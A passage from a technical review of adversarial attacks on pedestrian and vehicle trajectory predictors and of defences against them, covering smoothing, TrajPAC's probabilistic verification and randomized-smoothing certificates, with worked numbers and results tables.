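| L-GAP, ADAPT | none | 1.17 | 1.87 | 2.95 |
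| | positions, test only | 1.42 | 1.62 | 2.72 |
| | controls, test only | 1.16 | 1.51 | 1.43 |

The best result was on rounD, where smoothing the controls in training and at test time cut the error of Trajectron++ under a 0.25-metre attack to a tenth. But the error without an attack tripled, and this version needs retraining, while one of the main advantages of smoothing is that it can be used without it. On L-GAP, smoothing reduced the same predictor's error under that attack by less than 3 centimetres at best.

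No single setting was best in every case. ADAPT did best with noise on the controls, while Trajectron++ usually did better with noise on the positions unless it had trained with noise. More noise often made predictions worse. With control noise of 1 metre at test time only, the error of Trajectron++ on rounD under the 0.25-metre attack rose to 10.6 metres, twice the error without any defence. Schumann and colleagues conclude that smoothing consistently improves robustness with little loss of accuracy. That holds if one picks the right setting for each predictor, except that the loss for Trajectron++ on rounD isn't small.

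The attacks may also have been weaker than possible. In several settings the smoothed predictor had a slightly lower error under attack than without one. For Trajectron++ on rounD with heavy control noise, for example, the error was 0.89 metres under attack and 0.92 metres without. An attack aimed at the smoothed predictor should rarely lower its error. If the researchers computed the attacks against the unsmoothed predictor, an attacker who knew about the smoothing could do more damage, just as S-ATTack caused more collisions once it took the polynomial filter into account.

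### What changes for people on foot

Acceleration limits designed for cars barely constrain pedestrians. Braking at 2 m/s², a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour needs 7 seconds to stop, while a pedestrian walking at 1.25 metres per second needs 0.6. The bicycle model is also unsuitable for pedestrians because it can't represent a sidestep, and its curvature is undefined for someone standing still. Pedestrian research has no agreed dynamics model to replace it.

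The simplest substitute treats a person as a point with limits on speed and acceleration in any direction. Stopping a walker within one 0.4-second step takes a deceleration of about 3.1 m/s², which can serve as the acceleration limit. The most damaging attack on the constant-velocity rule moves the last two positions by d in opposite directions, which adds an acceleration of 3d / Δt². Under this limit, d can reach almost 17 centimetres, and the attack can move the end of the forecast by 4.2 metres along one axis, compared with 5 metres under S-ATTack's limit of 20 centimetres and no restriction on motion. If stopping takes two steps, the attack can still move it by 2.1 metres. The average changes that S-ATTack needed, 3 to 11 centimetres per position, also mostly fall within such limits, although its largest changes may not.

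Motion limits would therefore probably weaken attacks on pedestrian predictors much less than the drop from 4.05 to 0.25 metres on L-GAP suggests. Part of that drop also comes from the dataset recording ten positions per second, a rate at which even small jitter implies a very large acceleration.

Limits taken from recorded motion, as Zhang, Hu and colleagues used for cars, would also work for pedestrians without a dynamics model. Pedestrians in the recordings rarely stop dead or jump sideways, so these limits would be tighter than those of the human body. But they would partly reflect annotation noise, because independent errors of 3 centimetres in each position produce apparent accelerations of about 0.5 m/s². They would also exclude rare sudden movements that a car has to be ready for, such as a child running into the road.

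A pedestrian can carry out the hidden-collision attack by walking along the pavement as usual and stepping off the kerb at the last moment. Testing whether a predictor withstands small changes to the past trajectory does not cover this case, because the past trajectory is ordinary. The attack's success depends on whether the forecast gave any probability to the step into the road.

For smoothing, it could matter a lot whether the noise is added to positions or to controls. With steps of 0.4 seconds, independent noise of 25 centimetres on every position adds a random error of about 0.9 metres per second to the walker's apparent speed along each axis, which is not far below walking speed. If the noise is added to the acceleration instead, and displaces the last position by the same 25 centimetres, the error in speed is only about 0.14 metres per second, so the predictor can still infer the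 person's direction from the path.

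## PAC verification by sampling

Unlike an attack, a verifier has to cover every perturbation within the radius, and nobody can do this exactly for the pedestrian predictors in use. Zhang, Xu and colleagues therefore built TrajPAC, presented at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2023, which verifies a weaker, probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee. It establishes with 99 percent confidence that at most 1 percent of randomly drawn perturbations violate the verified bound.

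### Why exact verifiers do not scale

Many neural networks consist of units that pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. If the sign of every unit's input were known, the network would reduce to a linear function, whose worst value over a box of perturbations is easy to find. An exact verifier has to account for every combination of signs that can occur inside the box, and thirty units with undecided signs allow about a billion combinations. Solvers can skip most of them, but the problem is NP-hard, according to *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025), so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

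Faster verifiers bound the behaviour of each unit between straight lines. Their proofs are sound, but the bounds usually get looser with every layer, and loose bounds often prove nothing. Li, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Practical Robustness Analysis for DNNs based on PAC-Model Learning*, estimate that formal verifiers can handle hundreds to thousands of units, while one of the image classifiers they tested had almost 37 million. ERAN, a leading verifier of the faster kind, rarely proved robustness on small colour images once each colour value could change by 4 or more out of 255. The limits have changed little for networks that generate motion. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) still gives a few hundred units as the limit for one common family of tools, and calls the direct verification of planners with millions of units intractable.

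Trajectory predictors have two further properties that make exact verification harder. They draw their forecasts at random, so there is no single output to bound. A diffusion model such as MID also applies its network many times to produce one forecast, so any looseness in the bounds for one pass would carry over to the next. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses random samples to tighten the bounds inside the network, but the resulting guarantee is only probabilistic. Nobody appears to have tried this on a trajectory predictor.

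### Replacing infinitely many constraints with a sample

Control engineers had faced the same difficulty earlier. A controller should work for every possible value of the quantities its designer doesn't know exactly, so the design problem has infinitely many constraints. In *The Scenario Approach to Robust Control Design*, Calafiore and Campi (2006) proposed drawing some of these values at random and solving the problem for only those. They then bounded the share of the other values for which the solution fails.

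Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The Scenario Approach for Systems and Control Design*, give the result in the form that TrajPAC uses. Suppose the problem is convex and has d variables. If the number of samples K satisfies

K ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/η) + d)

then, with a confidence of at least 1 − η, the solution violates at most a fraction ε of all the constraints. According to *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), this corresponds closely to PAC learning, which Valiant introduced in 1984. "Probably" refers to the confidence 1 − η and "approximately correct" to the tolerated fraction ε.

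The result holds because at most d of the sampled constraints determine the best solution of a convex problem with d variables. Removing any of the thousands of other samples would not change the solution, so they act as a test that it has already passed. High confidence requires few extra samples because the required number depends on η only through a logarithm. At ε = 0.01, reducing the risk of a bad sample from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 billion takes about 3,700 more samples, however many variables the problem has. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 multiplies the number of samples by ten.

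Li, Sun and colleagues applied the method to neural networks in a tool called DeepPAC. They draw random perturbations of one image and record how far each wrong label's score lies below the right label's. They then fit an affine function, a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, to these differences. The bound applies because choosing the weights is a convex problem, even though the network itself is not convex.

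DeepPAC has been compared with PROVERO, a tool that only tests whether sampled perturbations change the label. On 12 networks that recognise handwritten digits, PROVERO mostly reported robustness to changes of more than 100 out of 255, although PGD found wrong labels at smaller changes. PROVERO's claim can still be true, because the misclassified images may fill a tiny fraction of the 784-dimensional space. DeepPAC also uses how close each sample came to changing the label. Its reported radius was mostly between the one ERAN could prove and the one at which PGD succeeded.

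### How TrajPAC works

TrajPAC applies this method to the distance Δ between the model's forecast for a perturbed input and a reference path, which is the ground truth for label robustness and the model's forecast for the unperturbed input for pure robustness. The method needs only black-box access to the predictor.

1. Draw perturbed pasts at random. Every coordinate of every person in the scene moves independently by an amount between −r and +r, with all amounts equally likely.
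2. Run the predictor on each perturbed past, draw 20 forecasts, and record the ADE of the one closest to the reference.
3. Fit an affine function Δ̃(X) = α·X + β to the recorded distances. The fit minimises the margin λ, the largest gap between Δ̃ and any recorded distance. This is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly.
4. Find the largest value of Δ̃ over the whole box. Each coordinate contributes most at one end of its range, so no search is needed. The upper bound on the distance is Δ̃(X̂) + r Σⱼ|αⱼ| + λ, where X̂ is the unperturbed past.
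5. Compare this bound with the safety constant s.

Suppose the fitted function gives 0.45 metres at the unperturbed past, the absolute values of its weights add up to 5, and the margin is 0.2 metres. With a radius of 3 centimetres, the bound is 0.45 + 5 × 0.03 + 0.2 = 0.8 metres, so the predictor passes at a safety constant of 1 metre.

TrajPAC outputs YES if the bound is below s. If the bound is above s, it looks for a real failure among the samples and also runs the predictor at the corner of the box where Δ̃ is largest. If either check finds a distance above s, the output is NO, and otherwise it is UNKNOWN. TrajPAC doesn't look for failures after a YES, because the guarantee permits a few.

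Each sample draws both a perturbation and a random set of forecasts, so the tolerated 1 percent is a share of all such combinations. The tolerated failures could come from a small region of perturbations that always cause one, or from a 1 percent chance of failure everywhere in the box.

For pure robustness, the proof by Zhang, Xu and colleagues pairs 20 forecasts from the perturbed past with one random forecast from the original past. This makes the test stricter than the formal definition, which does not account for forecasts that an attack removes. Suppose the pedestrian crosses the street in some of the original forecasts but in none of the 20 perturbed ones. The pairs in which the original forecast crosses then have a large distance, and the test can detect the loss if such pairs are common enough.

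### How many samples the bound requires

For a scene with N neighbours and T_p past positions per person, Zhang, Xu and colleagues state the bound as

K ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/η) + 2T_p(N+1) + 1)

Their experiments use ε = η = 0.01 and eight past positions. The table also gives the number of samples under a tighter condition. Campi and Garatti (2008) proved this condition in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, and the simpler formula follows from it.

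| Scene | Input coordinates | Samples, simple formula | Samples, tighter condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 16 | 4,321 | about 2,800 |
| Four neighbours | 80 | 17,121 | about 10,300 |
| Ten neighbours | 176 | 36,321 | about 20,900 |

The formula appears to undercount the variables by one. The linear program's variables are one weight per coordinate, the constant β and the margin λ, for a total of 2T_p(N+1) + 2. Li, Sun and colleagues also count the margin in DeepPAC. The correction adds 200 samples, which hardly matters.

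What matters more is that the cost grows with the crowd. TrajPAC limits this with focused learning, another technique from DeepPAC. A first batch of samples gives a rough fit, often by ordinary linear regression. The weights with the largest absolute values stay free, and all the others keep their values from the rough fit. A fresh second batch then determines the free weights, the margin and the guarantee. Because the first batch only decides the form of the function, it doesn't affect the validity of the guarantee. A second batch of T₂ samples allows at most

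εT₂/2 − ln(1/η) − 1

free weights. The experiments used 12,000 samples for three of the predictors, which allows 54 free weights, and 3,000 for MID, which allows 9. In a scene with five people, MID's second batch could thus adjust 9 of 80 weights. A poorer fit doesn't invalidate the guarantee, but it widens the margin, so more cases end in UNKNOWN.

### Results on pedestrian data

Zhang, Xu and colleagues picked three people at random from each of the five ETH/UCY scenes and tested four predictors on all 15 paths. The perturbation radius was 3 centimetres, and the safety constants were 1 metre for label robustness and 0.5 metres for pure robustness. The table lists the number of cases in which TrajPAC found a real failure. The remaining cases ended in YES or UNKNOWN.

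| Predictor | Average error without perturbation | Label robustness: NO | Pure robustness: NO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 0.43 m | 4 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| MemoNet | 0.40 m | 2 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| AgentFormer | 0.39 m | 13 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| MID | 0.30 m | 8 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

Accuracy on these paths doesn't explain the ranking. MID was the most accurate of the four models but still failed label robustness on more than half of the paths. AgentFormer failed on 13 of the 15 paths, while MemoNet, with almost the same average error, failed on two. One person in UNIV caused all four models to fail. The difference between AgentFormer and MemoNet is large enough to be meaningful even with so few paths, but the difference between Trajectron++ and MemoNet isn't. Cao, Xiao and colleagues also found AgentFormer somewhat more vulnerable than Trajectron++, though for vehicles.

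A single run with a distance above the safety constant is enough for a NO. Over tens of thousands of runs, a predictor may occasionally draw 20 poor forecasts in one run, even on unperturbed input. Running the predictor equally often on the unperturbed past would show how many of the failures come from the perturbation.

The tests at larger radii suggest that this matters. They cover one person in ZARA1 and two predictors. Each cell gives the bound and, after the slash, the largest distance in the samples, both in metres.

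| Predictor | Radius | Label robustness (s = 1 m) | Output | Pure robustness (s = 0.5 m) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemoNet | 3 cm | 0.98 / 0.81 | YES | 0.35 / 0.23 | YES |
| | 5 cm | 1.12 / 0.87 | UNKNOWN | 0.47 / 0.32 | YES |
| | 10 cm | 1.49 / 1.14 | NO | 0.72 / 0.49 | UNKNOWN |
| Trajectron++ | 3 cm | 1.01 / 0.86 | UNKNOWN | 0.45 / 0.37 | YES |
| | 5 cm | 1.07 / 0.86 | UNKNOWN | 0.48 / 0.38 | YES |
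| | 10 cm | 1.12 / 0.91 | UNKNOWN | 0.57 / 0.43 | UNKNOWN |

When the radius more than tripled, the largest distance from the ground truth rose by 5 centimetres for Trajectron++ and by 33 centimetres for MemoNet. Most of the spread for Trajectron++ therefore probably comes from its random draws. That randomness widens the margin λ at any radius and can prevent a YES for a predictor that hardly reacts to the perturbation.

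Averaged over the 15 paths, TrajPAC's bound exceeded the largest sampled distance by 0.20 to 0.38 metres for label robustness, depending on the predictor, and by 0.06 to 0.16 metres for pure robustness. Zhang, Xu and colleagues call their bounds tight, but these gaps are considerable compared with safety constants of 1 and 0.5 metres. They make TrajPAC cautious, which is better than erring the other way.

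They also attacked Trajectron++ and AgentFormer with PGD. PGD found no failure in any case where TrajPAC had output YES or UNKNOWN, and they conclude that the method is sound in practice. But PGD was a weak attack on these data. In the 17 label-robustness cases where TrajPAC had found a failure for one of the two models, PGD found one in only about a third. For pure robustness, it found none of the four failures. An attack that misses so many known failures could easily miss unknown ones. The comparison also doesn't cover MemoNet or MID.

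PGD did better on the Stanford Drone Dataset, with a radius of 2 pixels and a safety constant of 50 pixels. TrajPAC found Trajectron++ neither label-robust nor purely robust for any of the three people tested, and PGD succeeded in all six cases. MemoNet had no failures, and MID had one.

### Fitting takes a second, sampling takes hours

Zhang, Xu and colleagues describe TrajPAC as highly efficient because fitting the function and checking the bound take seconds. Running the predictor takes far longer. The table combines their sample counts for both batches with the speeds they measured on a desktop computer.

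| Predictor | Samples | Runs per second | Time to sample one case | Time to fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 42,000 | 52 | about 13 minutes | 1.0 s |
| AgentFormer | 42,000 | 12–16 | 43–57 minutes | 1.1 s |
| MemoNet | 32,000 | 0.9–1.9 | 5–9 hours | 1.1 s |
| MID | 7,000 | 0.13–0.14 | 14–15 hours | 0.15 s |

For MID, the 15 paths take about nine days of computation, even with a quarter of the second-batch samples used for the other predictors. Newer predictors that generate a forecast in one step would need much less computation for sampling.

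A YES also holds only for one person at one moment of one recording. A robot receives new positions every 0.4 seconds, and at the speed in the table, Trajectron++ could run about 21 times in that interval. If none of those runs failed, we could conclude with 99 percent confidence only that fewer than about 20 percent of random perturbations cause a failure. TrajPAC can therefore test a model before it is used, but it can't monitor the model during use.

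### What the affine function adds

A much faster test would give the same kind of guarantee. If 459 random perturbations all stay within the safety constant, one can conclude with 99 percent confidence that at most 1 percent of perturbations exceed it, because 0.99⁴⁵⁹ is just under 0.01. For MID, that would take an hour instead of 14. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) compares such a test on fresh samples with scenario optimization and conformal prediction. Of the three, only scenario optimization yields a fitted function and a guarantee together.

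Fitting a function is worth the effort if it shows what happens at the corners of the box, where random samples almost never land. Suppose a forecast is 0.5 metres from the ground truth, and the distance grows by 1 centimetre for every centimetre that any of the 16 coordinates moves in its harmful direction. The distance at the worst corner is 0.5 + 16 × 0.03 = 0.98 metres. Random perturbations mix harmful and harmless movements, so the largest distance among 12,000 samples would be only about 0.75 metres. An affine fit recovers the 16 weights exactly and gives a bound of 0.98 metres. With a safety constant of 0.9 metres, counting failures among the samples would suggest that the predictor is safe, while TrajPAC would run the predictor at the worst corner and output NO.

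Pure robustness is less favourable. Under the constant-velocity rule, a perturbation and its mirror image move the forecast by the same distance in opposite directions. An affine function that rises towards one must fall towards the other, so with many samples the best fit is nearly flat. It lies at about half the largest sampled distance and has a margin of about the same size, so the bound is roughly the largest sampled distance. The function gives almost no information beyond the samples, and any accidental slope raises the bound.

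The published numbers fit this explanation. In the tests on one person in ZARA1, Zhang, Xu and colleagues also ran the predictors at the corner that the fitted function predicted to be worst. For pure robustness, that corner did less damage than the worst random sample in all six settings. For Trajectron++ at 10 centimetres, it moved the forecast by 0.14 metres, compared with 0.43 for the worst sample. Part of the difference is due to chance, because the worst sample is the most extreme of thousands of runs. For label robustness, the damage at the corner was closer to that of the worst sample, and for MemoNet at 10 centimetres it was greater, at 1.19 metres against 1.14.

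A nonlinear function, such as a quadratic one, would suit pure robustness better, but it would have many more weights. For 16 coordinates, a full quadratic function has 153 weights instead of the 17 in a linear one, and the simple formula would require about 31,700 samples. Li, Sun and colleagues name more complex functions as future work.

### Which positions matter most

The fitted weights also show which coordinates the distance depends on. Zhang, Xu and colleagues divide the absolute weights by the largest one and call the result sensitivity. For one person in ZARA2, MemoNet was label-robust with a bound of 0.98 metres, while Trajectron++ had a bound of 1.76 metres.

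The most recent positions tended to have the highest sensitivity, and the person's own path often had the most influence. This agrees with the noise tests by Saadatnejad and colleagues. Among the neighbours, MemoNet was most sensitive to two people walking towards the person, and Trajectron++ to two walking away. Zhang, Xu and colleagues infer that Trajectron++ is easier to attack, since defenders would probably watch the people approaching.

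One scene is weak evidence for that conclusion. Dividing by the largest weight also removes the scale, so the neighbour who matters most may still matter very little. The weights are a poor guide to pure robustness because a position can have a weight near zero and still move the forecast a long way in both directions.

### Random perturbations and chosen ones

An attacker chooses a perturbation rather than drawing it at random, and the constant-velocity rule shows how much this matters. At a radius of 3 centimetres, an attacker can always move the rule's forecast by 0.59 metres on average. A random perturbation moves it by more than 0.5 metres only if all four coordinates of the last two positions lie near the ends of their ranges and the two positions move in opposite directions. This happens in about one in 550 uniform random draws.

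A guarantee with a 1 percent error rate can therefore hold for a predictor that an attacker can always break. TrajPAC would very probably still detect this failure, because about 22 of its 12,000 samples would show it. But this protection comes from the number of samples, and it disappears when the safety constant moves closer to the worst case.

| Safety constant | Share of random perturbations that exceed it | Chance that 12,000 samples include none of them |
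|---|---|---|
| 0.50 m | 0.18% | practically zero |
| 0.55 m | 0.008% | 37% |
| 0.58 m | 0.0001% | 99% |

In the last row, nearly every run would miss the failures. Whether TrajPAC would output YES then depends on how far the accidental slope raises the bound. Zhang, Xu and colleagues measured gaps of 0.06 to 0.16 metres for pure robustness, which suggests that the output would often be UNKNOWN. The bound can thus be more conservative than the guarantee requires, but no theorem ensures that it always is.

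Bahari and colleagues object that TrajPAC often needs more than 30,000 samples, and that its result is only probabilistic and depends on the distribution of the noise in the samples.

The share of failures can depend strongly on the noise distribution. Setting every coordinate at random to either +3 or −3 centimetres makes a quarter of all perturbations move the constant-velocity forecast by the full 0.59 metres. With the same radius and predictor as before, the share of failures at 0.5 metres rises from 0.18 to 25 percent. The theorem allows any distribution, including this one. It would be a better choice against attackers, since the worst perturbation of a predictor that responds almost linearly within the box lies at a corner. But the box has 65,536 corners for one person and about 10²⁴ for a scene with five people, so if the harm depended on many coordinates at once, sampling corners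 would miss the worst ones too.

The objection that TrajPAC takes a lot of computation holds for three of the four predictors, with 32,000 to 42,000 samples each. The method of Bahari and colleagues uses 100 samples per forecast, but the counts aren't directly comparable because their result applies to a modified predictor and they measure the perturbation in the L2 norm. TrajPAC can run with fewer samples, as it did with 7,000 for MID, but the fit is rougher.

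The guarantee is probabilistic by design, and how much this matters depends on the source of the perturbation. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) distinguishes whether any harmful perturbation exists from how likely one is. For tracking errors, the likelihood is useful to know. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues for robustness to most perturbations because training against the worst case is overly conservative and reduces accuracy. But the samples should then resemble real tracking errors, and uniform, independent errors of up to 3 centimetres in every coordinate are a convenient assumption. A tracker that smooths its output would probably make errors that change slowly from one position to the next, which do less harm to an extrapolated path. Errors would be far larger than 3 centimetres if a tracker briefly confused two people.

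A PAC guarantee mainly shows that a harmful perturbation would be hard to find by chance, whereas PGD uses gradients to search for one. Sampling can lower the tolerated fraction ε, but not to zero without further assumptions about how quickly the predictor's output can change. Zhang, Jin and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on TrajPAC, later used randomized smoothing, which changes the predictor so that a proof can cover every perturbation within a radius.

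## Certificates from randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing runs a network on many noisy copies of an input and combines the outputs. The noise limits how quickly the combined output can change with the input, which allows a proof that covers every perturbation up to a given size. The method needs only black-box access, so it also works for very large networks. But the proof applies only to the combined model, and the original network is still as vulnerable as before.

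### Smoothing a classifier

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the result on which the work on forecasts builds. Suppose a classifier f decides from a recorded path whether a pedestrian will cross the street. The smoothed classifier adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate, runs f on many such copies and outputs the more frequent answer. If f answers "will cross" for a share p of the noisy copies, and p is above one half, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer under every perturbation with an L2 norm below

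R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.2 metres and p = 0.9, R is 0.26 metres.

An attack that shifts the input by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ, so part of the cloud may leave the region where f predicts "will cross". We don't know the shape of this region, only that it contains a share p of the original cloud. Of all regions with that share, the one that loses the most of the cloud is a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to the shift and σΦ⁻¹(p) from the original input. The shift moves the input ‖δ‖ closer to the boundary, so the share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which reaches one half when ‖δ‖ = σΦ⁻¹(p). Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a radius larger than this without knowing more about f.

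For a neural network, p has to be estimated. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the most frequent label and 100,000 more to compute a lower bound on its share that holds with 99.9 percent confidence. Even if all n copies agree, this lower bound is only α^(1/n), where α is the allowed chance of error. The certified radius therefore can't exceed σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)), even for a model whose output is constant. At α = 0.001, this limit is 2.46σ for 1,000 copies, 3.20σ for 10,000 and 3.81σ for 100,000.

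### From labels to forecasts

A forecast consists of numbers, so the noisy outputs have to be averaged or otherwise combined instead of counted. The classifier proof carries over to the mean if each output coordinate has a known lower limit l and upper limit u. Bahari and colleagues obtain these limits by running the predictor on all the training data and recording the smallest and largest value of each coordinate. They then clamp every later forecast to that range. If m is the mean over the noisy copies, the mean under attack stays between

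l + (u − l) Φ(Φ⁻¹((m − l)/(u − l)) ± R/σ)

Suppose a coordinate ranges from −10 to 10 metres, the mean is 0, and R is half of σ. The bound is then ±3.8 metres, even if all noisy forecasts agree to the centimetre. The formula uses only the mean and the range, so the bound must also hold when half of the forecasts lie at −10 and half at 10.

Chiang and colleagues avoided this problem by using the median. Suppose σ = 0.2 and R = 0.1 metres, and let q be the 69th percentile of one output coordinate over the noisy copies of the unattacked past, so 69 percent of the copies produce a value of at most q. If we treat "at most q" as a label, the classifier proof applies. Since R/σ is 0.5 and 69 percent is Φ(0.5), an attack can't lower this share below Φ(0.5 − 0.5), or 50 percent. At least half of the values are still at most q, so the median can't exceed q. By the same argument, the median can't fall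 below the 31st percentile. In general, the median under attack stays between the percentiles Φ(−R/σ) and Φ(R/σ) of the unattacked values, even if the coordinate is unbounded.

The width of this interval depends on how much the noisy forecasts scatter. For the twelfth step, the constant-velocity rule multiplies an error in the last observed position by 13 and an error in the position before it by −12, so noise of 0.2 metres scatters the forecast with a standard deviation of 3.5 metres along each axis. The interval from the 31st to the 69th percentile then extends 1.77 metres to either side of the median. An attacker with an L2 radius of 0.1 metres can move the unsmoothed forecast by the same distance. The bound is therefore as tight as possible, but smoothing has not made the rule more robust, because the median of the noisy forecasts equals the unsmoothed forecast. Smoothing can only help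 a predictor whose output is nonlinear or discontinuous on the scale of the noise.

### Certified errors on pedestrian data

Bahari and colleagues were the first to certify trajectory predictors this way. They smoothed four predictors on Trajnet++, using 9 past positions, 100 noisy copies per forecast with σ between 0.08 and 0.4 metres, and a certified radius of 0.1 metres in the L2 norm. The median gave considerably smaller bounds than the mean, so they used it for the remaining tests.

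Randomized smoothing gives a box around each forecast position, and an attack can't push the smoothed forecast outside it. The certified FDE is the distance from the ground truth to the farthest point of the last box. The certified collision rate is the share of cases in which at least one neighbour lies inside the boxes.

| Predictor | FDE, original | FDE, smoothed | Certified FDE | Collision rate, smoothed | Certified collision rate |
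|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Force | 1.25 m | 1.26 m | 2.27 m | 8.0% | 46% |
| D-Pool | 1.14 m | 1.23 m | 2.00 m | 9.0% | 49% |
| AutoBot | 1.14 m | 1.17 m | 2.05 m | 9.3% | 53% |
| EqMotion | 1.12 m | 1.14 m | 2.07 m | 10.6% | 57% |

Smoothing reduces accuracy only slightly here, but the guaranteed worst-case error is nearly twice the ordinary error. EqMotion is the most accurate of the four models, but D-Pool has the lowest certified error, so Bahari and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model is not necessarily the most robust. The Social Force model had the widest bounds because it is very sensitive to input changes. Perturbations designed for neural networks rarely made it forecast a collision, but its repulsion rule evidently doesn't keep the forecast stable.

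An attacker may be unable to cause most of the collisions counted in the certified collision rate of 57 percent. For EqMotion, the last box is about 1.4 metres wide if it is square, and in a crowd such a box often contains someone, but the attacker can't move the forecast to every point of every box. Even for the constant-velocity rule, whose bounds are exact for each coordinate, no perturbation within the radius reaches the corners of the box.

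In their supplement, Bahari and colleagues compare the certificate with an actual attack on part of the data. PGD with the same radius raised the FDE of the unsmoothed EqMotion from 1.12 to 1.73 metres, while the certified worst case for the smoothed version was 1.87 metres. The guarantee is only 14 centimetres above the error that the attack caused in the original model. This doesn't prove that smoothing made EqMotion more robust, because the original model's worst-case error could be higher than 1.73 metres and the smoothed model's could be lower than 1.87. A direct comparison would need the smoothed model's FDE under PGD, but Bahari and colleagues show that attack only in individual scenes, where the forecasts stayed inside the boxes.

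Much of the bound's tightness comes from a denoiser, a small diffusion network, trained on trajectories, that removes the added noise before the predictor runs. Because the proof makes no assumption about the model, it applies to the denoiser and predictor together. At an FDE of 1.2 metres, the denoiser reduced the average half-diagonal of the last box from 1.20 to 0.78 metres. It also removed more noise than simpler filters. The denoiser reduced noise of 0.24 metres to 0.14 metres, while a fourth-order polynomial filter, which had given D-Pool little protection against S-ATTack, reduced it to 0.22 metres.

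In the main results, the attack can change only one person's past. When Bahari and colleagues perturbed everyone in the scene, the half-diagonal of EqMotion's last box grew from 0.99 to 1.21 metres at the same FDE. Smoothing increased the time per forecast from 0.07 to only 0.1 seconds, because a graphics card can process the 100 copies in parallel. It would take much longer with a slow diffusion model such as MID, for which 100 runs take about 12 minutes at the speed measured in the TrajPAC tests.

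### What 100 samples can prove

The proof uses the exact percentiles of the noisy forecasts, but a program can only estimate them. In their work on object detectors, Chiang and colleagues correct for this by drawing 2,000 noisy copies of the input, sorting the outputs, and moving outwards from the estimated percentile until the chosen value lies beyond the true percentile with 99.999 percent confidence.

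The algorithm of Bahari and colleagues has no such step and no confidence level. It takes the percentiles directly from the 100 samples, and a sample percentile falls on the wrong side of the true one about half the time. The table below shows what a correction would require at R = 0.1 metres, with 99 percent confidence for each bound separately. The last column assumes that the noisy forecasts are normally distributed.

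| Noise σ | Percentiles in the proof | Positions to use among 100 sorted values | Resulting interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 m | 11th and 89th | 4th and 97th | about 1.4 times as wide |
| 0.2 m | 31st and 69th | 20th and 81st | about 1.7 times as wide |
| 0.4 m | 40th and 60th | 29th and 72nd | about 2.3 times as wide |

A forecast has 24 coordinates, each with two bounds. Requiring 99 percent confidence for all 48 bounds together would roughly double the interval at σ = 0.2, but with 10,000 samples the interval would grow by only about 9 percent. The published certified errors are therefore estimates, probably somewhat optimistic, of what the method can guarantee. The four predictors differ by at most 0.27 metres in certified FDE, which is too little to rank them reliably without this joint correction.

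A smoothing certificate computed from finitely many samples is probabilistic, which is also Bahari and colleagues' objection to TrajPAC's result. But if a corrected certificate is right, it covers every perturbation within the radius, whereas TrajPAC's result allows for a few harmful ones.

### Smoothing several futures

The median can also mislead when the forecasts split between possible futures. Suppose 55 percent of the noisy forecasts turn left and 45 percent turn right. The median lies on the left path, but the range from the 31st to the 69th percentile includes both paths, so the box covers everything between them.

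Bahari and colleagues avoid this for a version of EqMotion with 20 outputs by smoothing each output separately and keeping the one with the lowest certified FDE. The certified FDE fell from 2.07 to 1.38 metres and the ordinary FDE from 1.13 to 0.39. The method relies on each output representing the same behaviour on every noisy copy. Trajectron++ and MID draw their forecasts at random, so the seventh forecast on one copy does not correspond to the seventh on the next unless the random draws are fixed. Picking the best output also requires the ground truth, so the result has the same weakness as best-of-20 scores.

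*Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (Figueiredo, Mathiesen et al., 2026) groups the noisy forecasts into clusters, discards the most extreme values within each cluster and averages the rest. The smoothed predictor outputs one of these averages at random, with a probability proportional to the size of its cluster. The paper's theorem gives a lower bound, valid for every perturbation within the radius, on the probability that the output lands in one of several boxes, one per cluster.

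The experiments on clustered smoothing used vehicles, not pedestrians, from L-GAP, a driving simulator dataset with left turns. A test car drove on whenever the predictor gave a probability above 95 percent that the other driver would wait. In 200 scenes, the other driver turned anyway in 2.5 percent of cases with clustered smoothing, 7.5 percent with ordinary averaging and 16.5 percent with averaging after removing outliers. Averaging had merged "turn" and "wait" into one forecast that looked certain. However, the guarantee for clustered smoothing can weaken with each additional cluster, and the method assumes that separate boxes can enclose the clusters, which may not hold for the possible paths of a pedestrian in an open square.

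### TrajRS and its two certificates

Zhang, Jin and colleagues take a different approach in TrajRS. They reduce each forecast to "safe" or "unsafe" and apply the classifier theorem directly. The steps for one scene are:

1. Add Gaussian noise to the recorded pasts of everyone in the scene, n times.
2. Run the predictor on each noisy copy and draw several forecasts.
3. Decide whether the copy is safe. For robustness of the optimal prediction, the closest of 20 forecasts must lie within the safety constant s of the ground truth. For robustness of all possible predictions, the predictor draws 1,000 forecasts per copy, and at least 99 percent of the predictor's forecasts must lie within s with 99.9 percent confidence. In practice, no more than one of the 1,000 may miss.
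4. Compute a lower bound p on the share of safe copies. If it is above one half, the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p).

TrajRS also returns a representative forecast. It clusters the forecasts from all copies and picks the most central member of each cluster, so each representative is a path that the predictor produced. For the optimal prediction, it forms 20 clusters and uses the representative closest to the ground truth. For all possible predictions, it forms one cluster. If the chosen forecast misses the ground truth by more than s, TrajRS issues no certificate.

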